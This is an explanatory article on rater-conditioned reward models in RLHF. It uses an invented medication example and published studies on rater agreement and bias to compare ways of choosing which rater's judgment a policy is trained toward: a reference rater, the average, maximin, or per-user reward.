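# Which rater should a rater-conditioned reward model be set to when a policy is trained on it?

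## What choice does a rater-conditioned reward model leave open?

A rater-conditioned reward model predicts how one particular person would judge a language model's response. To build an ordinary reward model, companies that make chatbots pay raters to read several responses to the same prompt and mark which they like better. The companies use those marks to build a program that gives any response a score, then train the chatbot to write responses that score high. An ordinary reward model takes in only the prompt and the response, while a rater-conditioned one also takes in the rater, so the same response can score 4 for one person and −3 for another.

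Training needs a definite score to maximise, so whoever runs it must choose a rater setting, which is the rater, or the rule for combining raters, that the reward model uses to score responses. The candidates are one expert, an average over everybody, the group that the chatbot serves worst, and each user in turn. These can lead to very different chatbots. One way to compare them is by how close each comes to careful judgment, meaning the verdict a rater would give and stand by if they had enough time and the relevant facts, and could check those facts and hear objections.

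### From comparisons to a trained policy

The general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two research groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a machine's objective from people's preferences between behaviours, instead of writing it by hand. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, and is still a good guide to the steps.

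About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were many more comparisons than prompts. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the language model on another 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's score replacing human judgment. The contractors preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still presents this sequence from 2022 as the standard pipeline.

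Raters compare because comparing is easier than the alternatives. Most people can say which of two answers they would rather have, and far fewer can write the ideal answer or give it a score out of ten that means the same thing on Tuesday as it did on Monday. But a comparison is not a number, and getting from one to the other takes an assumption. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the reward. Then

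P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. If they differ by 1, the rater picks the response with the higher reward 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4.

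Fitting the reward model then means finding the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison, the training program computes −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ) and adjusts the model to lower the average. The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and about 2.13 when it scores the winner 2 points below, which leads to a larger adjustment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes the assumption's popularity to the simple loss it gives, and cautions against taking it to capture every source of variation in what people prefer.

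With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy. The policy is the language model in training, seen as a rule π that gives each response a probability. They look for the π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

where E is the average over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy writes. The model π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that imitates the contractors' example answers (papers call it the reference policy). KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: take the responses that the policy writes, ask how much likelier the policy makes each one than the starting model did, and average the logarithms. The number β sets the price of straying. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging it. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy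 tends to collapse on to a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution, which helps in what follows. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

So training shifts the starting model's probabilities towards responses with higher reward. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. Nobody can compute the solution directly for a real language model, because making the probabilities sum to 1 requires adding up a term for every text the model could write, so engineers approximate it step by step.

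Building the reward model and training the policy are separate jobs. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues list practical advantages of this split, including that developers can test the reward model by itself and train the policy on prompts that no human has judged. With a rater-conditioned model, the split also lets developers choose the rater setting after they have collected the raters' judgments and before they train the policy. They can therefore change the setting without collecting new judgments.

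### When the rater becomes an input

The formulas above contain one r, but raters don't all share the same one. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and most comparisons had only one contractor's label because of cost. A pooled reward model, which developers fit to everyone's comparisons without recording who made each one, has to treat all disagreement between raters as noise.

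*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper on why people choose inconsistently, describes how the same overall split in choices can arise in different ways. If 60% of choices favour one option, every person might pick it with probability 0.6, or 60% of people might always pick it while the other 40% never do. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of about 0.4 in both cases. The distinction matters when a chatbot is trained to give the favoured response, because in the first case nobody minds much which response they get, while in the second 40% of people get one they always reject.

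*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) gives a similar example, in which some users want detailed answers and others want short ones. A pooled model ends up scoring the two styles alike, although no user is indifferent between them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry reward cannot represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters with different rewards, so a pooled model misfits such a population however many comparisons it learns from.

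Making the rater an input repairs this. Each rater u gets a separate Bradley-Terry model:

P(u prefers y₁ to y₂, given x) = σ( r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u) ).

Papers differ in what they use for u. Shirali and colleagues use a type of user, as does *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), while Poddar and colleagues use a short code that a neural network infers from a few of one person's comparisons. Conditioning on u can require little extra information about the comparisons, since Poddar and colleagues need to know only which ones came from the same person.

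The objective for training the policy uses the average of r(x, y), but the new model gives r(x, y, u), whose value depends on u. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers might one day condition models on the preferences of particular groups, but added that deciding whose preferences to use would be hard. Four years later, Liu and colleagues list as an unsettled question whether the target should be an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personal utility, or some robust aggregate.

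There are four main ways to fill the gap.

**Reference rater.** Choose one rater u*, real or constructed, and reward r(x, y, u*).

One option is to train the policy on the **average reward** across all n raters, (1/n) · Σᵤ r(x, y, u). The average can weight raters unequally if someone can justify the weights.

**Maximin.** Divide the raters into groups g, and look for the policy that solves

max over π of { min over g of E[ r(x, y, g) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) }.

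Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought this rule into language-model training from the theory of social choice.

**Per-user reward.** Reward r(x, y, user), the predicted judgment of the very person who will read the response.

These options differ in what they score as well as whom they favour. A reference rater or an average gives each response a fixed score, so the standard pipeline works as before, including the exact solution. Maximin scores whole policies instead of individual responses, because which group fares worst depends on what the policy tends to write across all prompts. A group could do badly on medical questions but well on recipes, and do fine overall.

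A policy trained on the per-user reward needs information about who is asking, so Poddar and colleagues give it the user's code as an input alongside the situation it responds to. Without that information, the per-user reward reduces to the average. If five people are equally likely to send a prompt and nothing in the policy's input indicates which of them did, the expected reward for a response is the mean of their five rewards.

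### Five raters and a question about tablets

An invented case shows how far apart the settings can be. A user takes tablets for high blood pressure, feels fine, and asks whether to stop taking them. Of three possible responses, Response A reassures the user and agrees that stopping is reasonable. Response B bluntly tells the user that feeling fine is no evidence that the tablets are unnecessary. Response C urges the user to talk to a doctor before changing anything.

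Five people rate them. Four are ordinary raters with identical tastes, who like to see a worried person treated kindly and know little about blood pressure. The fifth is a specialist. Suppose the reward model has learned all five perfectly.

| Response | Each of the four ordinary raters | Specialist | Average of the five | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reassures and agrees | 4 | −3 | 2.6 | −3 |
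| B: corrects bluntly | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C: urges a talk with the doctor | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

Averaging the raters' scores selects A, since (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 − 3) / 5 = 2.6, and so rewards the chatbot for telling someone to stop taking their medication. Using the specialist as the reference rater selects B. Maximin selects C, which no rater ranks first. A policy that mixed the responses could not do better for the worse-off group, because any mixture that raises the ordinary raters' score above 2 lowers the specialist's below 2. The per-user reward selects A when any of the four ordinary raters asks and B when the specialist does.

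"Picks" is shorthand here, because the penalty keeps a trained policy from putting all its weight on one response. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equal chances, and β is 1. The trained policies then give the three responses these probabilities:

| Rater setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist as reference rater | 0.2% | 73.0% | 26.8% |
| Average reward | 59.4% | 8.0% | 32.6% |
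| Maximin | 13.6% | 31.7% | 54.7% |
| Per-user reward, ordinary rater asking | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Per-user reward, specialist asking | 0.2% | 73.0% | 26.8% |

A weaker penalty makes all of these more extreme. At β = 0.25, the average-reward policy gives A about 92% of the time. The five raters and the perfect reward model are the same in every row of the table, so better prediction would not shrink the gap between telling three in five users to stop their tablets and telling one in five hundred.

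The numbers also don't show which row is right. The four ordinary raters gave A a 4 without knowing that high blood pressure often causes no symptoms, and we can't learn from a model of their choices whether they would still give it a 4 if they knew. The specialist's 3 for B could be challenged too, because a blunt correction may be accurate and still make the user less willing to keep taking the tablets.

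### What the rewards do not pin down

Two properties of Bradley-Terry rewards affect how much weight numbers like these can bear when they come from real comparisons.

The first concerns constants added to the rewards. If we add 10 to each of the specialist's rewards, A, B and C score 7, 13 and 12. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the predicted choices do too, and no number of comparisons could distinguish the new rewards from the old. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding to a single reward any term that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. In a rater-conditioned model, the added term can depend on the rater as well as the prompt.

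Adding a constant to a reward is harmless when there is only one reward, and developers choose the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the contractors' example answers scored zero on average. The constant is also harmless when the policy is trained on a reference rater's reward, per-user rewards or the average. If one rater in five gives every response 10 extra points, the average for all three responses rises by 2 and their order stays the same. Maximin is affected because it compares one group's level of reward with another's, and raters' choices between responses contain no information about levels. In the table, C gives both groups a reward of exactly 2, which is an assumption that no set of choices between A, B and C could have established.

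The other property concerns scale, and it is the more awkward one. Raters differ in how steadily they act on what they prefer. One reads both responses twice, while another is tired and clicks. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model this, with a consistency parameter for each rater. Call it k, and write v for how much the rater values a response. The probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ becomes

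σ( k · ( v(y₁) − v(y₂) ) ).

At k = 0 the choices are random, and as k grows the rater comes closer to always choosing the response they value more. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) calls k a measure of deliberateness. But only the product of k and the difference in value can be inferred from a rater's choices. If an ordinary rater chooses A over C 88% of the time, the reward difference is 2. That could be a difference in value of 1 from someone with k = 2, or a difference of 4 from someone careless with k = 0.5. The size of a rater's rewards therefore depends on both how strongly the person feels and how consistently they answer.

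Economists who study consumer choice have faced this problem for decades. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) restates that utility is identified only up to scale in the logit model, which is the same formula under another name. The documentation of *logitr* (2022), a package for fitting such models, warns that coefficients from different data sets cannot be compared directly because each set has its own error scale. The same warning applies to two raters, who are in effect two data sets. Economists get around this by fixing the effect of price and reading the other coefficients as amounts of money a buyer would pay. Chatbot responses have no prices, and no other common unit is obviously available.

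*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) interprets the same utility difference both as intensity of preference and as ease of comparison. A rater may choose very consistently between two responses because the contrast is easy to see, and still not care much which one the user gets.

Some of this can be fixed, though mostly within one person's preferences. Poddar and colleagues observed that rewards fitted to binary choices can have vastly different scales for different users, which makes it harder to train a shared policy. They bound the scales by scoring pairs differently, which makes training more stable but doesn't show which users care more. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, estimate preference strength from side information such as how long a rater took, because quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences. On synthetic data with simulated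 response times, their method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83% of the data. But people differ in speed, so the method can compare response times only among one annotator's answers. It can rank one person's preferences by strength, but it can't compare their strength with that of another person's preferences.

For a policy trained on one rater's rewards, scale matters little. Doubling all the specialist's rewards has the same effect as halving β, so B stays on top and its share rises from 73% to 88%. Scale matters more when rewards are averaged across raters. Doubling the specialist's rewards to −6, 6 and 4 doesn't change the specialist's ranking of the three responses, but the averages become 2.0 for A, 1.2 for B and 2.4 for C, so C now wins. If the specialist's original rewards are multiplied by anything above eight, B wins. A specialist who held the same opinions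 but answered more consistently would therefore have changed what the average-reward policy tells the user about the tablets.

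## What would a careful rater endorse, and how could anyone tell?

Careful judgment is hard to use as a standard for comparing rater settings because nobody can observe it directly. The term can also mean two different things.

On the checkable reading, careful judgment is the verdict that any competent, careful rater would reach on a question that evidence can settle. For example, evidence can settle whether feeling fine shows that someone no longer needs blood pressure tablets. Such a question has one right answer, so when two raters disagree, at least one is wrong, and a developer has good reason to look for the rater who is most often right.

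On the reflective reading, careful judgment is what each rater would endorse after thinking it over. Two people who know the same facts about blood pressure and have heard each other out may still differ, with one wanting a blunt answer and the other a gentle one, and neither is mistaken. Each rater therefore has a separate target, and the developer still has to combine the targets or serve each person separately.

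Many comparisons involve both. Suppose the four ordinary raters in the tablets example learn that high blood pressure often causes no symptoms, and now score the responses −3 for A (reassures and agrees), 1 for B (corrects bluntly) and 3 for C (urges a talk with the doctor). The specialist's scores stay at −3, 3 and 2. The averages become −3, 1.4 and 2.8, so the average-reward policy now favours C instead of A. But the specialist still prefers B to C while the others prefer C, and learning more about blood pressure might not change that. How much the choice of rater setting matters therefore depends on how much of the raters' disagreement would remain if they all judged carefully.

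### Three jobs a rater can do

Developers rarely say what they are using raters' judgments for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles.

In the extension role, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. Raters try to answer as the designers would, and a designer who thinks a rating is wrong can overrule it.

In the evidence role, a rater's judgment gives the designers a reason to believe something, even if they were inclined to disagree. It can be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a phrase offensive.

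In the authority role, raters get to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose verdicts give developers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not the verdicts are correct. A single rater lacks this authority, but a group might gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers agree to be bound by its verdicts.

The roles lead to different ways of running the rating process:

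| Role | Whom to select | How to validate the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgments | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or with each other | One verdict per comparison, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Check whether raters agree with each other | One verdict per comparison is usually enough |
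| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither agreement nor designers' labels | Keep the percentages on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither agreement nor designers' labels | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The checkable reading of careful judgment fits evidence about facts. The reflective reading is closest to evidence about a community's views, though a poll records what people think now, not necessarily what they would think after reflection. The reflective reading also partly fits the authority role, since both take people's own views as the source of the answer. But authority doesn't depend on care, and a legislature's vote is binding even if half the members haven't read the bill. A developer who wants representatives' careful judgment has to give them time and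 information before they decide. Coyne thinks authority and evidence can be combined in this way, and cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts carry weight both because jurors are randomly chosen and because they tend to reach the truth.

The extension role by itself fits neither reading, because its target is whatever the designers judge. If the designers want to get the facts right, it matches the checkable reading. Coyne says they should then choose raters who are good at getting the facts right, rather than raters who resemble the designers.

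Coyne classes OpenAI's work on GPT-3 as mostly extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by agreement with the researchers' labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Anthropic's early work looks more like evidence, because the company let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne's example of authority is "jury learning", in which developers choose which groups of raters decide a label, and in what proportions.

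Many projects mix the roles without meaning to. OpenAI's instructions asked raters to make sure responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne objects that a rater couldn't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. This could be a particular problem for rater-conditioned models, because if one rater was guessing at company policy and another was giving a personal opinion, the model will learn the difference as a difference in taste.

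Coyne advises asking what kind of standard each question rests on. He would run separate rating processes for medication dosage, which calls for evidence about facts, and political controversy, which calls for authority. The tablets question involves both a medical fact and a matter of manner, so it would need raters in more than one role.

### How often raters agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's raters compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is no higher given the margins of error. Their agreement with each other ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest. Using the majority verdict of three raters instead of a single rater's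 verdict raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues found a similar rate of agreement among their contractors, about 73%. They also hired a second group, who had not taken the screening test and whose ratings were not used in training. This second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so agreement doesn't seem to have depended on careful recruitment.

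Figures from 2025 and 2026 are in the same range or lower. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. One would expect this difference if more of the legal questions are checkable, though experts still often disagreed about law. In *TaP* (2025), people comparing ordinary chatbot responses agreed almost 80% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people asked which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time.

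These figures measure error only if the raters were trying to judge the same thing. An agreement rate of 56% would be alarming for a question about dosage, but might be fine for a question about which argument a person finds persuasive. A rater-conditioned model isn't limited by the 71.4% agreement rate that *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the ratings. If two experts disagree consistently, each for their own reasons, a model given the identity of the expert who is judging could predict both of them better than they predict each other. Even a model with no information about individual raters can exceed their agreement rate. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the majority verdict 72.0% of the time.

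### One rater, asked twice

One way to tell how much disagreement between raters is noise and how much reflects different views is to ask the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten raters return after three days and repeat 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Slight preferences were so much less stable than strong ones that the project left them out when testing models.

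Suppose a rater judges the same pair of responses twice, independently, and each time picks the one they usually favour with probability p. The two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. One rating in five would then go against the rater's own usual choice, and two people with identical tastes would agree only 68% of the time. On these numbers, the 71% to 77% agreement between different raters is no clear evidence that their tastes differ.

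That conclusion would be too strong, because the tasks differ and the sample is small. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and some of the changes may have been to a tie. But the result does mean that nobody can infer differences in taste from an agreement rate without first knowing how often each rater agrees with themselves.

Asking raters whether they stand by a verdict is not a reliable check either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response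 as "specific and accurate" although it got the facts wrong.

The swap was hard to catch because participants no longer saw the two responses side by side. Some may have noticed and said nothing, and 40% showed some sign of awareness. Still, if people will defend a choice they never made, defending their real choice is weak evidence that they judged carefully. A second rating is more informative when the rater doesn't know the first.

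### Rater state bias

Some changes in a rater's verdicts may be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters working under sustained strain, for example after many hours of reading distressing material for low pay. It uses "rater state" for a person's mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions while rating. Rater state bias occurs when ratings reflect that state as well as the quality of the responses.

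The concern is that this kind of error need not average out. Let p₀ be the probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ when they are not under strain, f the fraction of ratings that they make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability. The data then show a preference probability of

p₀ + f · δ.

Suppose a fifth of the ratings come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one of two responses. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions makes the estimate of 53% more precise but doesn't bring it back to 50%. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these ratings gives the favoured response a reward about 0.12 higher. Policy training with a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the odds of that response by e^(0.12/β), which is 1.13 when β is 1 and about 1.6 when β is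 0.25.

Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also drift in the same direction. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't make it larger.

Specifically, they hypothesise that strained raters come to favour responses that validate the user immediately and unconditionally and delay practical advice. The most direct test would be whether this preference grows as a rater sees more distressing content, but that requires rating histories that companies keep private. They therefore propose an audit that outsiders can run on finished models. An auditor would give each model 200 prompts covering trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect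 at least five responses to each prompt. Software would then measure features such as how early a response first validates the user's feelings. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model.

This method has not yet been tested on data. The values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative, and the evidence that raters work under strain comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses. Even a positive audit could not show that rater state was the cause, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, because models also differ in their training data and objectives.

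The few observations from other projects on whether raters' judgments stay consistent over time are mixed. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether turns of phrase in research papers were annoying. One of them labelled 5.6% of recent items annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another batch labelled on a different day, with no drift within either batch. Stiennon and colleagues included a standard type of comparison in most batches to check for drift, and found that raters' preferences stayed roughly constant.

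Making the rater an input doesn't remove rater state bias. If someone did all their rating while exhausted, r(x, y, u) predicts how that person rates when exhausted. Standard testing may not reveal the problem, because developers usually check a reward model against ratings held back from training, and the same raters in the same condition may have produced both sets. Accuracy on held-back ratings is also insensitive to random labeling errors. When Wu swapped 10% of the preference labels in a training set, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

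### Stand-ins for a careful rater

Since careful judgment isn't available, developers have to use something close to it, such as labels that experts have reviewed and settled, second ratings given after raters have had a chance to check, or ratings made once the consequences are known.

**Adjudicated expert labels.** In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a project on anxiety in Arabic social media posts, two annotators labelled 1,000 posts and disagreed on 489. One author then proposed a label for every post by following written guidelines, a second author checked each proposal, and the two settled their differences by discussion. They chose a label that neither annotator had given in 80 of the disagreements, and changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the annotators had agreed. No weighting of the two annotators could have recovered these 200 labels.

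This can happen in fewer cases when raters choose between two responses, because if two raters disagree, one of them must have picked the response the reviewers prefer. But reviewers can still overturn a unanimous verdict, as they would if all four ordinary raters had approved of stopping the tablets.

The reviewed labels aren't necessarily right, however. *Beyond the Keyword* warns that the first reviewer's proposals may have anchored the second reviewer. *DeliChess* (2026), which labelled group discussions of chess puzzles, suggests how much seeing an official answer can influence annotators. Its twelve trainee annotators matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time at first, and 92.3% after seeing those labels and revising their work. The paper cautions against reading the second figure as independent agreement.

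Experts also agree least on the cases where a developer most needs them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that language models all labelled alike, and 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts assessed responses for emotional support, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a response soothed the user but 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user. Adjudication would produce a single answer in such cases whether or not one exists. It therefore suits the checkable reading, but can erase the differences that the reflective reading is meant to keep.

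**Re-rating after checking.** The test closest to the definition of careful judgment would have people judge the same pair twice. The second time, they would have sources to consult and objections to consider, but no reminder of their first choice. A second group, who would judge twice without any help, is needed because if raters repeat themselves only 68% of the time, about a third of verdicts will change anyway. If 40% changed with help and 32% without, only the extra 8 percentage points could be attributed to checking.

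Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, against 73% on the main sample. If agreement on the discussed pairs had also started at 73%, someone would have changed their mind on at least 22 of every 100. But those pairs may have been different to begin with, and the figure doesn't show whether people had found an error or had just given way.

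Raters may give way to each other in discussion. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) asked a small group to label sentences for prejudice against autistic people. Working alone, half of them called certain sentences ableist but not specifically anti-autistic. When they labelled as a group, they stopped using that category and became less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist". Discussion made the labels simpler, but not obviously more considered.

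Extra time spent on a rating is also ambiguous. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read while comparing responses. People who agreed with each other re-read more often, while people who disagreed switched back and forth between the two responses more often. Some raters take longer because they are thorough and others because they can't decide, so a developer can't identify the careful ratings from time alone.

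Re-rating is the only one of the three stand-ins that keeps each rater's own view, so it is the natural choice for the reflective reading. But raters correct only what they can check, and the result depends on who selects the sources and objections.

**Later outcomes.** *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a shopping chatbot, one trained on ratings given at the end of each conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulation of what the shopper would experience afterwards. A language model gave the ratings in training, but 200 people took part in the final test. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products before deciding whether to buy.

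People who used the conventionally trained chatbot rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average after making their decision, and people who used the one trained with simulated outcomes rated it 3.69. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated their chatbot again. The average fell to 2.65 for the conventional chatbot but was 3.71 for the other. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to return the product, was 0.64 for the conventional chatbot and 0.23 for the other.

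This is the strongest evidence here that a missing fact can change a verdict, and the change was large enough to reverse the chatbots' ranking. Each person used only one chatbot, so the test doesn't show how many people would change their minds about which of two responses was better. The test was also unusually clear-cut, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the buyer can find out immediately.

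Someone who stops taking blood pressure tablets may feel fine for years, and if nothing goes wrong they may look back on Response A as good advice. Simulating the outcomes avoids the wait. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to mislead, as long as the simulator never sees what the chatbot said. But a simulator that wrongly treats stopping the tablets as harmless will pass that mistake on to the rater. Outcomes also can't show whether a user would have preferred a gentler answer, even when they show whether the user kept taking the tablets after a blunt one.

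## How well does the model know the rater it is set to?

The tablets example assumed that the reward model had learned all five raters perfectly. Real reward models have much less data to learn from. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 participants in PRISM, a public dataset of people from 75 countries judging chatbot responses, or about 19 comparisons per participant. With so few, the model may predict something close to the average rater even when the developer sets it to the specialist, and the policy could then tell people to stop their tablets.

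### How a model represents a rater

The simplest method is to give each rater an identity token, a label the model receives with the prompt and response. A similar method gives each rater a learned vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training until the model's predictions fit that rater's comparisons. Both methods work only for raters who took part in training. The code that Poddar and colleagues infer from a few comparisons also works for new raters.

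However, the model can end up making the same predictions whatever code it receives, so that changing the rater setting has no effect. This failure is called posterior collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports it in Poddar and colleagues' method and suggests two causes. The code is unreliable early in training because comparisons are noisy and hard to compress, and the model can already predict choices fairly well from the prompt and responses alone. One test is to reverse all of a rater's choices and recompute the code, which should change a lot because the reversed choices describe someone with opposite tastes.

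Another approach sorts raters into clusters, often by expectation-maximization, and fits one reward to each cluster. Each reward is learned from many people's comparisons, but everyone in a cluster gets the same predictions. If the specialist agrees with the ordinary raters on most topics, the model may put all five in one cluster and miss the specialist's disagreement with the others about blood pressure.

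A developer can also describe the rater in a written value profile. The developer might write, for example, that the rater wants facts stated plainly and dislikes flattery. A language model then uses the profile to judge responses. The rater can read and correct a profile, but not a vector. The accuracy of the judgments depends on whether the description is right and whether the language model applies it properly.

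### Reward features, step by step

The fourth representation treats each person's reward as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write it in a form equivalent to

r(x, y, u) = w_u · f(x, y) = w_u1 · f₁(x, y) + … + w_ud · f_d(x, y).

Here f₁ to f_d are numbers that describe a response to a prompt, and the weights w_u measure how much rater u likes or dislikes each one.

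The method begins with comparisons from many raters, each labelled with an anonymous rater number. Training adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under

P(u prefers y₁ to y₂, given x) = σ( w_u · ( f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂) ) ).

Nobody has to name the features in advance, and raters don't have to explain their choices, but the developer has to choose how many features to learn. With too few, the model can't represent how raters differ, and with too many, it can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, which doesn't help with new raters.

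When a new person arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights. This is logistic regression, in which any minimum is the best one. It takes little data because there may be only 32 weights to fit, while the network that computes the features has billions of parameters.

Suppose that training on the tablets example has produced two features, which seem to measure comfort and accuracy:

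| Response | Comfort | Accuracy | Ordinary rater (weights 1 and 0) | Specialist (weights 0 and 1) | New rater (weights 0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reassures and agrees | 4 | −3 | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| B: corrects bluntly | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C: urges a talk with the doctor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The developer doesn't see the new rater's weights and has to infer them from choices. If the new rater prefers C to A, then −2w₁ + 5w₂ is probably positive, and if they also prefer C to B, then 2w₁ − w₂ is probably positive too. Taken at face value, these two choices put the weight on comfort between 0.5 and 2.5 times the weight on accuracy. The new rater doesn't have to write anything or judge any other topic for the developer to get this estimate. The range is still wide, but each further comparison can narrow it.

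Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 60,829 pairs of responses with synthetic raters. They defined each rater by whether it liked or disliked each of 13 programmed properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The reward model didn't have access to these properties and had to learn its own features. Thirty comparisons from each of 500 new raters were enough to adapt it well. With only 10 comparisons it predicted about 70% of choices, while the language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same 10 examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. Refitting only the last layer of a pooled reward model didn't help either, so the features had to come from training that distinguished between raters.

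Thirty comparisons is probably optimistic for humans. The synthetic raters always chose the response they liked better, whereas the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices. Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as raters, since these at least reflect human data. With 50 comparisons for each new rater, reward features matched or beat a pooled model in most cases.

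Their theory also bears on how to spend a budget for comparisons. Take m raters who make n comparisons each. For large m, their bound on the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error across the population is roughly

√( 2g · ( W/n + B ) / m ).

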